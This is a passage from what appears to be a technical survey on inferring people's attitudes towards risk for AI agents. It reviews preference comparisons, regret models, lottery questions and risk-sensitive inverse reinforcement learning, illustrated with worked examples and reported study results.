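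Consistency also depends on how easy a difference is to see. Whitfill and Slocum compare a response that fixes an obvious spelling error with one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. People would choose the better response nearly every time in both cases, so the two improvements would be equally important under the Bradley-Terry model. In the running example, a viewer can see at a glance whether a robot has delivered anything, but may have to count to tell 11 parcels from 5. Her counting errors would make the agent cautious even if she were risk-neutral.

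Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that learns only from comparisons can always find the language model its developer would most prefer. They focus on how to trade one prompt off against another. One model might correct a dangerous error on a medical prompt while another improves the wording on two harmless ones, and the second would win more comparisons. Choosing a model resembles choosing between gambles, because the developer doesn't know which prompts users will send.

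Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better response. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such answers and reported that each took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than an ordinary comparison. On held-out examples, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. The amounts also clustered more closely around the middle than the Bradley-Terry model implies. So they contain information that the comparisons lack, although the annotators did not actually have to pay.

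Even so, such payments need not reveal a person's attitude towards risk. Whitfill and Slocum assume that each dollar is worth the same to a person however many she has. If the returns in the running example are sums of money, Alice would pay up to 5 to have 5 instead of nothing, and up to 6 to have 11 instead of 5. The resulting scores are 0, 5 and 11, so the agent gambles against her wishes. The same problem arises for Bob if the returns are parcels and he values every parcel equally. His payments would accurately show how much he values each outcome, but his caution comes from how he weighs probabilities, which can't be learned by asking him about sure outcomes.

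### Long trajectories in place of lotteries

Marklund and Van Roy argue that a learner does not need choices between lotteries. They point out that an infinite trajectory mixes outcomes over time much as a lottery mixes them by chance, and that long enough clips can approximate this effect as closely as we like.

To see how this works, imagine a user comparing two long runs. One yields 5 at every step. The other yields 11 on a share f of the steps and 0 on the rest. If she finds them equally good, and we set the reward for 0 at zero, then

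r(5) = f × r(11).

Longer runs let us adjust f more finely, so the comparisons determine the spacing of the rewards to any precision. This holds whatever the exact form of the noise in the user's choices, as long as she picks the run she prefers more than half the time.

This gives the right answer for some users, such as someone who receives an amount each day, uses it up that day, and values a long run by the sum of the square roots of the daily amounts. She finds the two runs equally good when f is about 67 percent. An agent that learned from her answers would accept a one-day gamble only if the chance of 11 exceeded 67 percent, as she would want.

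Alice's utility, however, depends on her total. Over 100 steps, a run that yields 5 each time gives her 500, and one that yields 11 half the time gives her 550. Both totals are certain, so she prefers 550. She, Bob and anyone else who wants a larger total would find the runs equally good when f, the fraction of steps that yield 11, is 5/11, or about 45 percent. An agent trained on these answers would choose an even chance of 11 over a sure 5 on behalf of each of them.

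Marklund and Van Roy avoid this problem by assuming that the user ranks lotteries by their expected cumulative reward. For such a user, receiving 11 half the time is as good as a 50% chance of receiving it all the time. Their method finds the rewards of someone who satisfies the assumption, but it can't show that a particular user does. If she doesn't, her answers may still fit the model perfectly, as Alice's do here.

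The method also requires long clips. Marklund and Van Roy note that short clips are enough if the noise is logistic, but then the learner again depends on the form of the noise. When they simulated users comparing three-step clips in a five-by-five grid, it took roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error in the rewards to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Unfinished clips

An ordinary clip can help reveal a user's attitude to risk if it ends just after the agent takes the risky action, before anyone knows the result. A user who compares it with a clip that ends with 5 has to evaluate the gamble itself. Alice and Bob would choose the 5, and a risk-neutral user would choose the gamble.

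Her answer also depends on what she expects to happen next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which participants' beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected their preferences. A viewer who rejects the unfinished gamble may dislike the risk or think the agent will probably lose, and we cannot tell which from one answer.

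Marklund and Van Roy designed their model to separate people's goals from such beliefs. It scores a clip by adding up the clip's rewards and adding V, the value the user attaches to the clip's final state. In their example, one user wrongly believes that a robot can pass through a wall and come out on the other side of the grid. Her mistake affects V but not the learned reward, so the agent can discard V and keep the reward.

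This separation may be a problem when the user is cautious. When Alice rejects the unfinished gamble, the model can explain her answer with a low V for its final state, without changing the rewards for 0, 5 and 11. The agent would then discard her caution along with V, just as it discards the other user's mistake about the wall.

### Judging the decision instead of the result

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by how good the decisions in it were. They measure this by regret, which in their model means how far the agent's actions fell short of the best available ones:

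regret = sum over the steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)].

Here V\*(s) is the highest expected return available from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a and acts optimally afterwards. This regret concerns an agent's actions within a clip, whereas the regret we used to measure misalignment concerns whole policies and the user's certainty equivalents.

In their example with a prize of 11 and a loss of 10, the gamble is better on average than the safe action. A user who judges the decision rather than its result rates a clip of a loss as highly as a clip of a win, and prefers both to a clip of the safe action. If the prize is 9, she prefers the safe action to both. Her answers therefore show which action she considers best, even though each clip shows only one result.

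Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the correct optimal policies, whether or not the answers contain noise. But the guarantee covers only the environment in which the clips were made. If Alice judges decisions by her own standard, her preference for the safe clip shows only that she scores an outcome of 5 more than half as high as an outcome of 11. Her scores for outcomes of 0, 5 and 11 could be 0, 3 and 5, or they could be 0, 4 and 5. If the chance of 11 rises to 70 percent, the gamble's average score is 3.5 in both cases, so an agent with the first set of scores gambles and an agent with the second takes the safe option.

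The proposal also assumes that people can recognise a good decision and will prefer it to a lucky one. Someone who sees a clip of a winning lottery ticket might well prefer that clip to one in which nobody bought a ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or its outcome, and that training or interface design can influence which they use.

They tested both models in five-by-five gridworlds. Each contained one safe cell worth 50 and between one and seven risky cells, which gave a better or a worse result with equal probability. Every other move had a reward of -1. Simulated users compared 3,000 pairs of three-step clips in each gridworld, judging them either by regret or by the sum of rewards, and the learner used the same model as the users. The table shows how many times out of ten gridworlds the resulting policy was close to optimal.

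| Better and worse result of a risky cell | Average | Regret, with or without noise | Sum of rewards, no noise | Sum of rewards, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 or −50 | 475 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 or −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 or −1,000 | −450 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The regret model succeeded in all the gridworlds. The usual model failed in every one where the agent should have gambled for a reward of 1,000, even when the simulated answers contained noise. Noise has almost no effect at these stakes, because when one clip scores 50 points more than another, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a wrong answer less than once in a billion billion comparisons. The learner therefore gets little more than a ranking of the clips.

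In the second and fourth rows, the outcomes have the same order from best to worst: the risky cell's better result, the safe cell, an ordinary move, and the risky cell's worse result. Yet the agent should seek the risky cells in one case and avoid them in the other. Without noise, the usual model failed in both cases. Order alone doesn't explain this, because a learner that drew the same conclusion both times would have been right once. Details of the fitting procedure may have contributed.

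The simulated users in this experiment were all risk-neutral, because they judged decisions by expected reward. The experiment therefore tests whether a learner can recover the size of rewards when outcomes depend on chance. A test of risk alignment would also need users like Alice and Bob. The regret model had another advantage, because its simulated users had worked out the best decision before they answered.

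Knox and colleagues also collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who watched a van making deliveries on a grid. The regret model predicted their answers better than the sum of rewards did, with a cross-entropy of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would score 0.69. People evidently considered where a clip left the van, as well as what happened during the clip. But their answers could not reveal how they felt about risk, because every move had a predictable result and the instructions told them to maximise the van's financial outcome.

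### Why uncertain decisions are more informative

The regret model gets its information from comparisons in which a good decision can have a bad result. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) mathematically analyses a simpler case, in which an observer watches someone make a series of yes-or-no decisions and tries to infer how that person weighs two kinds of mistake.

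One of their examples is whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test shows that the traveller doesn't have a dangerous disease, nobody would impose a quarantine, so the decision reveals nothing. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people will decide differently depending on how they weigh public health against individual freedom.

Laidlaw and Russell represent this trade-off by a number c between 0 and 1, where c is the loss from acting when one should not have and 1 − c is the loss from failing to act when one should have. A person who minimises expected loss acts whenever the probability that acting is right is at least c.

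We can describe the running example in the same terms. Let acting mean taking the gamble, which is the right choice if it is going to win. Taking it and losing costs u(5) − u(0), and refusing it when it would have won costs u(11) − u(5). After rescaling, so that the two costs add up to 1,

c = (u(5) − u(0)) / (u(11) − u(0)).

An observer can find the utility of 5 by noting the odds at which a person starts to gamble, without assuming anything about how often that person makes mistakes. On the scale we used earlier to measure u, this utility is about 0.45 for a risk-neutral user and 0.67 for Alice.

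Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions. Here p_c measures how often the person faces odds close to her threshold. If the odds vary evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If odds near the threshold come up only a tenth as often, it takes 738. When every decision is clear-cut, p_c is zero, and they prove that no algorithm can reliably estimate c from any number of decisions.

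The analysis also covers people who decide imperfectly, such as a doctor who looks at blood pressure and heart rate but ignores the other test results. Under certain conditions, an observer can still recover c exactly, but may need to see more decisions if they don't know which information the doctor ignored.

Laidlaw and Russell did not test these theorems on people. The theorems assume that the observer knows the odds and that the person maximises expected utility. The second assumption is false for Bob, who starts to gamble for 11 at the same odds as Alice. An observer who relied on it would infer that he has Alice's utilities and then choose wrongly for him between a sure 8 and an even chance of 16 or 4.

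### Learning from comparisons between lotteries

If users compare lotteries, their answers can reveal their attitudes towards risk, but the learning algorithm must still be able to represent those attitudes, which is the second problem that Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz identify. Tung and colleagues examined this problem with their simulated robot among pedestrians. The simulated users compared actions, each represented by the results of 50 runs, so each user in effect chose between two lotteries.

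The users' underlying reward was a weighted sum of five features of a result. The largest weights were 0.30 for progress towards the goal and −0.25 for collisions. One user ranked actions by the average of this reward. Two others followed cumulative prospect theory, one with the parameters Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people and the other with a stronger sensitivity to risk. In the stronger version, losses counted three times as heavily as gains, and the weighting formula turned a probability of 2 percent into about 14 percent. A collision in one of the 50 runs could therefore influence that user's choice about as much as seven collisions would influence someone who used the actual probabilities.

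Tung and colleagues trained two learners on the answers, and both used the Bradley-Terry model for noise in those answers. One assumed that users rank actions by their average reward. The other assumed that users follow prospect theory, and estimated their risk parameters together with the weights of the five features. The researchers then had each learner choose actions in new scenes and measured how much worse its choices were by the simulated user's standard. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

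Each learner did better with the kind of user it assumed. For the two users who followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner's errors fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the simpler learner's errors stayed higher. Tung and colleagues suggest that the simpler learner accounted for these users' caution by distorting the feature weights. For the user who ranked actions by their average reward, the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters made learning less efficient.

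This is some evidence that representing risk attitudes explicitly can help, but Tung and colleagues call their results preliminary, and no human subjects took part. The prospect-theory learner used the exact type of formula that generated the answers, an advantage it may not have with real people. The other learner was also very limited. It treated the value of a result as a weighted sum of its features, so it could not represent even Alice, who maximises expected utility. A learner that allowed for curved utilities might have made up some of the difference without prospect theory.

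### Questions that would reveal a risk attitude

A few well-chosen questions about lotteries can distinguish users whom no comparison of outcomes could tell apart.

| Question | Risk-neutral user | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or 5? | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 or 0? | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A sure 5, or an even chance of 11 or 0? | Gamble | 5 | 5 |
| A sure 8, or an even chance of 16 or 4? | Gamble | Gamble | 8 |

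Measuring an attitude to risk precisely also takes fewer questions than observed decisions, because the questioner can choose the odds. After asking about an even chance of 11, the questioner can ask about a 75 percent chance if the user declined or a 25 percent chance if she accepted, and continue to halve the interval. If the user makes no mistakes, four answers locate her threshold to within about 3 percentage points. An observer who has to wait for suitable decisions needs 74 decisions for a precision of 5 points.

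Describing a lottery to a user is harder than showing her a clip. Marklund and Van Roy consider distributions over infinite trajectories far too much information for a person to process. We could instead show her a sample of runs for each option, but with 50 clips per option, each lasting 1 to 2 seconds as in the study by Christiano and colleagues, one comparison would take 100 to 200 seconds to watch. Contractors in that study needed only 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips.

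Samples also represent rare events poorly. If an action causes a collision 2 percent of the time, there is a 36 percent chance that none of 50 clips will show one. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one would take 149 clips. For a user who mainly fears rare disasters, we may therefore have to state the odds in words or numbers. This is much quicker than showing clips, but Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may find abstract comparisons hard to evaluate, which could bias their answers. As we saw earlier, answers about hypothetical gambles also don't reliably predict what people do when the stakes are real.

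Another option is to summarise each policy. In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe policies by a few meaningful attributes and ask users to compare the descriptions. To ask fewer questions, they leave out any policy that another one beats on every attribute. In tests with simulated preferences in two environments, their method needed fewer questions and produced policies that fitted the preferences better.

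Whether Alice can express her risk preference depends on which attributes the summary includes. If it listed only the average return, the risky policy's 5.5 would beat the safe policy's 5, and the filter would remove the safe policy before Alice could choose it. If the summary also listed the worst possible return, neither policy would beat the other on both attributes, so the filter would keep both and Alice could choose between them. To learn a user's risk preferences, a designer must therefore decide in advance which features of a lottery might matter to that user.

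We could ask less of the user by using ordinary clips to learn how she ranks outcomes and a few lottery questions to learn her attitude towards risk. If we assumed that her utility was some power of the return, a single threshold would determine the power. A threshold of 67 percent for the gamble on 11 would give the square root, which is right for Alice but wrong for Bob. The question about 16 or 4 would expose the mistake. If a user is more cautious with large sums than with small ones, or with her health than with her money, we would have to repeat the questions for each kind of decision the agent will make for her.

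## What demonstrations reveal about risk

A person who drives a car or invests her savings chooses between lotteries, because she acts before she knows how things will turn out. Her behaviour therefore reflects her attitude towards risk, which comparisons of completed clips leave out. But her behaviour also depends on how bad she finds each outcome and on the odds she believes she faces, and an observer sees only the combined effect.

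### One behaviour, three explanations

Suppose three drivers each follow another car. A driver who keeps a long gap loses 1 unit to delay. A driver who keeps a short gap loses nothing unless the car ahead brakes hard, which happens 1 percent of the time and causes a collision.

| Driver | Loss from a collision | Weight she gives to the 1 percent chance | Weighted loss from the short gap |
|---|---|---|---|
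| Dana | 150 | 1% | 1.5 |
| Erika | 50 | 3%, because she gives small risks extra weight | 1.5 |
| Fay | 50 | 3%, because she overestimates how often cars brake | 1.5 |

All three drivers keep the long gap. If Erika and Fay treat every small probability as three times its true value, watching the drivers on roads with slightly different odds of hard braking doesn't help tell them apart. Each driver switches from the short gap to the long one when the true chance of hard braking passes about 0.67 percent.

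Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a demonstrator maximises expected return under the true probabilities. Only the reward can then explain a driver's caution, so the learner assigns each driver a collision penalty of 150.

The inferred reward predicts all three drivers well until the probabilities change. Suppose the car ahead stops on ice, and an agent with the inferred reward will certainly hit it unless the agent steers into a fence, for a loss of 100. The agent chooses the fence. This is right for Dana, but Erika and Fay lose 100 to avoid a loss of 50. Neither extra weight on small risks nor a wrong belief about braking matters once the collision is certain.

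Erika also needs a different agent from Fay. An agent that knows the true odds should keep the short gap for Fay, whose expected loss from it is only 0.5. It should keep the long gap for Erika if her extra weight on small risks is an attitude the agent should respect.

### Inferring a set of probabilities

Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues introduced risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning in 2017, and Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, extended it. They model the demonstrator as someone who judges uncertain costs by a coherent risk measure, which is any measure ρ that obeys four rules:

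- If one cost is never higher than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher either.
- Adding a sure cost raises the risk by exactly that cost.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any other multiple.
- The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

A theorem from mathematical finance shows that every coherent risk measure has the form

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of E_q[Z],

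where Z is the uncertain cost and P is a set of probability distributions. Singh and colleagues call P the risk envelope. The demonstrator acts as if she judged each action by the worst distribution in this set. If P contains only the actual distribution, she is risk-neutral, and if it contains every distribution, she considers only the worst case. Conditional value at risk lies between these extremes.

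Bob, who squares the probability of a gain, fits this model. For two equally likely outcomes, his envelope contains every distribution that gives each outcome a probability between 25 and 75 percent. In the running gamble, the worst of these distributions gives him a 25 percent chance of 11, so the gamble is worth 2.75 to him, as before. Alice does not fit the model, because adding a sure amount to her wealth changes which gambles she accepts.

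The envelope can also represent dislike of unknown odds. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the 10-dollar prize is for red or for black. No single probability of red in the second urn explains both preferences, but a set of probabilities from 30 to 70 percent does, because the worst chance of winning is then 30 percent whichever colour wins.

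### How each choice cuts down the envelope

A simple case shows how the learner uses a demonstration. Suppose that a driver picks a gap u between 0 and 10 metres, after which the car ahead either brakes or speeds up. Her cost is (10 − u)² if it brakes and u² if it speeds up. With a probability v of braking, the gap with the lowest expected cost is 10v. Now suppose she picks 7 metres. The learner knows her costs and reasons as follows:

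1. Her envelope must contain a distribution that makes 7 metres the best gap, which means v = 0.7.
2. Under this distribution, the expected cost of a 7-metre gap is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 49 = 21.
3. She judges a gap by its worst distribution, so no distribution in her envelope gives this gap an expected cost above 21.
4. At 7 metres, speeding up is the more expensive event. Any v below 0.7 would make the expected cost higher than 21, so the learner discards all of these.

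Suppose braking on a wet road adds 100 to her cost, whatever the gap. A risk-neutral driver would not change her gap, because the gap has no effect on the extra cost. If this driver moves back to 8 metres, braking is now the higher-cost event, and the same reasoning rules out every v above 0.8. Her envelope therefore runs from 0.7 to 0.8.

When more than two events are possible, each demonstration rules out the distributions on one side of a flat boundary, which the learner finds by linear programming. Singh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the costs, a learner given unlimited and sufficiently varied demonstrations can use the remaining distributions to predict every choice exactly. In a simulated system with three possible disturbances, about 20 demonstrations were enough for a close approximation.

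Many demonstrations don't narrow the inferred risk envelope, because earlier ones have already ruled out the same distributions. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the envelope Majumdar's group inferred for one participant still covered almost every possible distribution. A robot often causes the disturbances that a person responds to, so Chen and colleagues let it choose ones likely to narrow the envelope in a new direction. They report that the estimates then converge faster and vary less.

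So far the learner has known the demonstrator's costs. When it doesn't, Singh and colleagues write the cost as a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to the car ahead. The expected cost of an action then depends on the products vⱼcₕ, where vⱼ is the probability of event j and cₕ is the weight of feature h. Their algorithm treats each product as a single unknown and narrows the set of possible products, which is enough to predict choices. To recover the probabilities and weights separately, they scale the weights to sum to 1, as the probabilities already do. Adding up the products for one event then gives its probability, and adding up those for one feature gives its weight.

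The separation is only approximate, because the linear program does not require its solutions to factor into probabilities and weights. The separation also requires features that matter after several different events. In the three-driver example, a collision can happen only after hard braking, so the drivers' choices between gaps depend on the product of the probability and the loss. A probability of 1 percent with a loss of 150 gives the same product as a probability of 3 percent with a loss of 50.

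### The driving study

Singh and colleagues tested their approach on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The participants had to follow an erratic driver as closely as possible without colliding. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car had a 30 percent chance each of doing nothing, accelerating or slowing down, and a 10 percent chance of changing lanes. The researchers told participants about these manoeuvres but not the probabilities. Each participant practised for about a minute, then drove for one minute to provide training data and another to test the predictions.

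Because drivers plan over several manoeuvres, cutting down the envelope exactly is intractable. The researchers instead assumed that people usually but not always choose the better action, and searched for the envelope and cost weights that made the recorded driving most probable. Their model has a nested objective, which applies the risk measure again at each manoeuvre. They compared it with a standard model that minimises expected cost under the true probabilities.

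The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten participants, with errors 2.6 to 22 percent smaller and about 11 percent smaller on average. The improvement was largest for Participant 2, who stayed about six car lengths behind the leader. The envelope inferred for this driver gave slowing down a probability between roughly 50 and 85 percent, although the actual probability was 30 percent. Participant 4 stayed about three car lengths behind, and the inferred envelope suggested risk neutrality. The two models did about equally well for this driver, as they should if the driver has no unusual attitude to risk.

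Singh and colleagues argue that changing the cost weights alone could not have produced the same predictions. The weights they report for two participants support this, though they don't entirely fit the simple story about Dana and Erika. For participant 5, the standard model gave a weight of 0.19 to coming too close, while the risk-sensitive model gave 0.07. We would expect this confound, because the standard model treats caution as a dislike of being close. For participant 2, however, the standard model gave the lower weight, 0.05 compared with 0.09. With several weights to adjust, a model that can't represent caution may distort them in ways that are hard to predict.

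The leading car behaved according to the same probabilities in training and testing, so the study doesn't show that the inferred attitudes would apply to new odds. It also can't distinguish Erika from Fay, because the participants had to learn the odds by driving. Participant 2 may have feared a collision with a slowing car, or may have believed that the car slowed down more often than it did.

### Fitting a prospect-theory value function

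Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, take their model of the demonstrator from behavioural economics. Their version of prospect theory uses a value function v with separate formulas for results above and below a reference point y₀:

v(y) = k₊(y − y₀)^ζ₊ for gains, and v(y) = −k₋(y₀ − y)^ζ₋ for losses.

The factors k₊ and k₋ set how heavily gains and losses count. Exponents ζ below 1 make a person cautious about gains and risk-seeking about losses. A risk envelope that includes the actual odds can't represent this combination, because the worst distribution in the envelope never makes a gamble look better than its expected value.

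The model applies v to surprises instead of to rewards. Let Y be the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The value z of an action is then the number that satisfies

E[v(Y − z)] = v₀,

where v₀ is a fixed acceptance level. To see the effect, take v₀ = 0 and a demonstrator who counts every shortfall double but otherwise values results linearly. For the gamble on 11 or nothing,

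0.5 × (11 − z) − 0.5 × 2 × z = 0,

so z is about 3.67, and she takes the sure 5.

To learn from demonstrations, the algorithm starts with a guess at the parameters and computes the value of every action in every state. It uses these values to predict how often the demonstrator will take each action. It then compares the prediction with what she did, changes the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and repeats. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that this direction, the gradient, is well defined and computable. To make the calculation converge faster, they also adjust the value function near the reference point, where the usual curve is infinitely steep for exponents below 1.

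They demonstrated the method on a gridworld and on a model of passengers who decide whether to accept a ride as prices change. They based the passenger model's transition probabilities and rewards on a ride-sharing company's data on prices and travel times.

The fitted parameters have a clear meaning, but the researcher must choose the family of value functions in advance. Singh and colleagues consider this a serious limitation because it is hard to know which family suits a given task. They also object that every update requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. Another problem is that a gradient method returns one set of parameters even when others would explain the demonstrations equally well.

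### Learning a utility function when the reward is known

Lazzati and Metelli study this last difficulty. They distinguish three problems: inferring the utility function U when the reward is known, inferring the reward when U is known, and inferring both. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the second problem with a linear U. They solve the first problem, which they call utility learning. As before, they assume that the demonstrator maximises the expectation of U(G).

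The feasible set contains every increasing utility function that makes the demonstrated policy optimal. In the running example, let U(0) = 0 and U(11) = 11. If the demonstrator takes the sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or 0, we learn only that U(5) is at least 5.5. Alice's utility for 5 is about 7.42 on this scale, but any value from 5.5 up to 11 is equally consistent with the choice.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that this ambiguity can defeat each of the main uses of a learned utility function. The first use is to predict what the demonstrator would do elsewhere. In their example, action A gives returns of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 with equal probability, while action B gives 0.25 or 0.75. The demonstrator chooses A. Two utility functions that explain this choice differ only in the value they give to 0.75:

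| Return | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Now suppose B gives 1 with 30 percent probability and 0 otherwise, while A stays the same. B is worth about 0.60 under both functions, but A is worth about 0.51 under the first and 0.75 under the second. The first function therefore predicts a choice of B, and the second predicts a choice of A. A similar example shows that predictions can also fail when the rewards change and the odds stay the same.

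The second use is to train an agent on the learned utility, but the agent can then make mistakes even in the original environment. Suppose the demonstrator takes a sure 0.5 instead of a 9 percent chance of 1. One utility function in the feasible set makes the two options equal, so an agent trained on it might take the gamble. Another gives 0.5 almost the same utility as 1, so a demonstrator with that function would get less than a tenth as much expected utility from the gamble as from the sure amount. Lazzati and Metelli note that copying the demonstrator's actions directly would avoid this mistake. However, an agent that only copies her actions has no guidance in an unfamiliar situation.

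The third use is to evaluate other policies by the demonstrator's standard. If she can guarantee herself the highest possible return, choosing it reveals nothing about how she values intermediate returns. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, two utility functions that fit her behaviour give a sure intermediate return values that differ by 1, on a scale from 0 to 2.

### What several environments add

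Demonstrations in more environments shrink the feasible set, because the utility function has to be consistent with all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that we could determine U completely if we knew the demonstrator's best policies in every environment with a given number of states (at least three), actions (at least two) and steps (at least two).

Their proof uses the method for measuring utility described earlier, which varies the odds of a gamble until it is exactly as good as a sure return. In the environments they consider, both results of a gamble share the reward for the first step, so no gamble can pair the lowest possible return with the highest. They therefore link three gambles with overlapping returns and solve the resulting equations.

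The theorem shows that demonstrations can in principle reveal as much as questions about lotteries, but only if the observer controls the environments. Someone watching an ordinary driver can't adjust the odds of a collision to find the point where the driver becomes indifferent.

The observer can also use additional environments to test the model. No utility function explains all of Bob's choices, so the feasible set becomes empty once he has demonstrated enough of them. The observer can then conclude that Bob does not maximise the expected utility of his return.

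Lazzati and Metelli provide two algorithms for working with a limited number of demonstrations. Both allow small errors, because limited data determine the feasible set only approximately.

CATY-UL checks whether a proposed utility function explains the demonstrations. In each environment, it estimates the expected utility of the returns the demonstrator obtained, then computes the highest expected utility any policy could achieve. The gap between these values shows how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour under the proposed function. The algorithm adds up the gaps across environments and accepts the function if the total is below a chosen threshold.

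TRACTOR-UL searches for a utility function that fits:

1. Start with any increasing utility function and compute the best policy for it in each environment.
2. Compare how often this policy and the demonstrator obtain each return.
3. Raise the utility of returns that the demonstrator obtains more often, and lower the utility of those that the policy obtains more often.
4. Adjust the result so that utility still increases with the return and does not rise too steeply, then repeat.

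The final estimate is the average of the functions found along the way. Both algorithms round returns to a grid because tracking past rewards exactly would produce an enormous number of possible totals.

### The experiments on utility learning

To test their model, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in each state of a five-step task with monetary rewards, for each amount they might already have earned. The participants knew all the odds. Ten of them changed at least some of their actions depending on past earnings. A model in which people respond only to the current state cannot reproduce this behavior, and all the earlier risk-sensitive methods for Markov decision processes that Lazzati and Metelli review use such models.

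The result is stronger evidence that people track past earnings than that they maximize expected utility, because someone who judges gains and losses from a fixed reference point would also respond to what she had already earned. Another limitation is that the choices were hypothetical.

Running TRACTOR-UL on these answers suggested that data from one environment does little to narrow down the utility function. The algorithm converged fastest when it updated the utility function in very large steps, with a step size of 100 for one participant. Lazzati and Metelli attribute this to the fact that many utility functions fit the data, so even a crude search soon finds one. In simulations with several environments, fewer functions fitted and much smaller steps could work best.

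### When both the reward and the attitude are unknown

Lazzati and Metelli call the joint problem the most interesting and challenging of the three, and leave it for future work. Part of the difficulty is harmless. In a one-step task, a reward equal to the amount earned with a square-root utility leads to the same choices as a reward equal to the square root of that amount with a linear utility. These two cases can't be distinguished from demonstrations of one-step tasks, but an agent doesn't need to distinguish them to serve Alice in such tasks.

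The difference matters over several steps, where taking the square root of each step's reward changes the order of sure trajectories. Tasks without chance could therefore help the observer, because a demonstrator's attitude towards risk does not affect what she does in them. Skalse and Abate's theorem about Markovian rewards implies that a complete ordering of sure trajectories would determine the reward up to scale and offset, given their condition on discounting. One could then add chance to the tasks and use the known reward to infer U.

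This procedure needs many predictable tasks, since each one shows only which trajectory the demonstrator likes best. It also assumes that she adds up rewards step by step and wants the same things in both kinds of task. The outcomes that matter most may never appear in a predictable task. For example, we could distinguish Dana from Erika by watching each choose between the fence and a certain collision, but drivers seldom face that choice and nobody would set it up as a test.

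Several groups have tried to infer both parts by making extra assumptions. According to Lazzati and Metelli, Ziteng Cheng and colleagues (2023) model the demonstrator with conditional value at risk and design new environments to reduce the ambiguity. Haoyang Cao and colleagues (2024) give sufficient conditions for identifying two utility functions and a person's discounting, but they apply utility to each moment's reward instead of the total. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) let a neural network learn how people plan, which could capture almost any attitude towards risk. Their method needs many demonstrations, even across several environments, and does not produce a separate utility function that another agent could use.

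More recent work considers the whole distribution of returns. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) incorporates these distributions into reward inference, and *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) treats imitation as reproducing the demonstrator's return distribution. An agent that succeeds at this has the same probability of each return as the demonstrator, whatever her reasons for choosing that distribution. If the available distributions change, however, the agent needs to know those reasons to choose as she would.

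### Which departures from risk neutrality are mistakes

Even unlimited demonstrations in every environment would not tell an agent which parts of a person's behaviour it should copy. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from how she falls short of getting it. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, where the planner is whatever process turns the reward into actions. Any behaviour fits many combinations of the two. If someone takes the sure 5 instead of the gamble, for example, all of these explain it:

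- She wants to take the safe action, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants to take the risky action, and she always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing in particular, and she takes the safe action by habit.

No amount of observed behaviour can rule out these explanations, because we can specify the reward or the habit separately for each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not rule them out either, since they are hardly more complex than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of a person's goals, attitudes and errors is likely to be more complex.

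The methods described here avoid the problem by assuming a particular planner. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the demonstrator maximises expected utility without error, so any miscalculation she makes becomes part of the inferred utility function. In Singh and colleagues' model, the envelope reflects both her caution and her false beliefs. Ratliff and Mazumdar's parameters include loss aversion, which many people show but might not endorse on reflection.

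Mixing risk attitudes with errors does little harm to prediction while conditions stay the same. A self-driving car needs to predict what the driver in the next lane will do, including her mistakes. But the mixture matters when the car drives on her behalf. In the epidemic experiment described earlier, people's choices depended on the wording. An agent that could predict the choice under each wording would still have to decide which choice to follow.

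Changing what the demonstrator knows can give better evidence. If we tell Fay that cars brake hard 1 percent of the time, and she believes us, she will close the gap, whereas Erika will not. Singh and colleagues' study could include another minute of driving after participants learn the true probabilities. If participant 2 still stayed six car lengths behind, a false belief about the leading car would be a less plausible explanation.

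Correct information doesn't settle every case. Savage gave up his Allais choices on reflection, but other people keep theirs. An agent's designer could treat a choice as the person's real attitude if the person would stand by it when informed and given time to reflect. This rule seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about whose preferences deserve respect, and the designer has to make it before the demonstrations can show what risks the agent should take.

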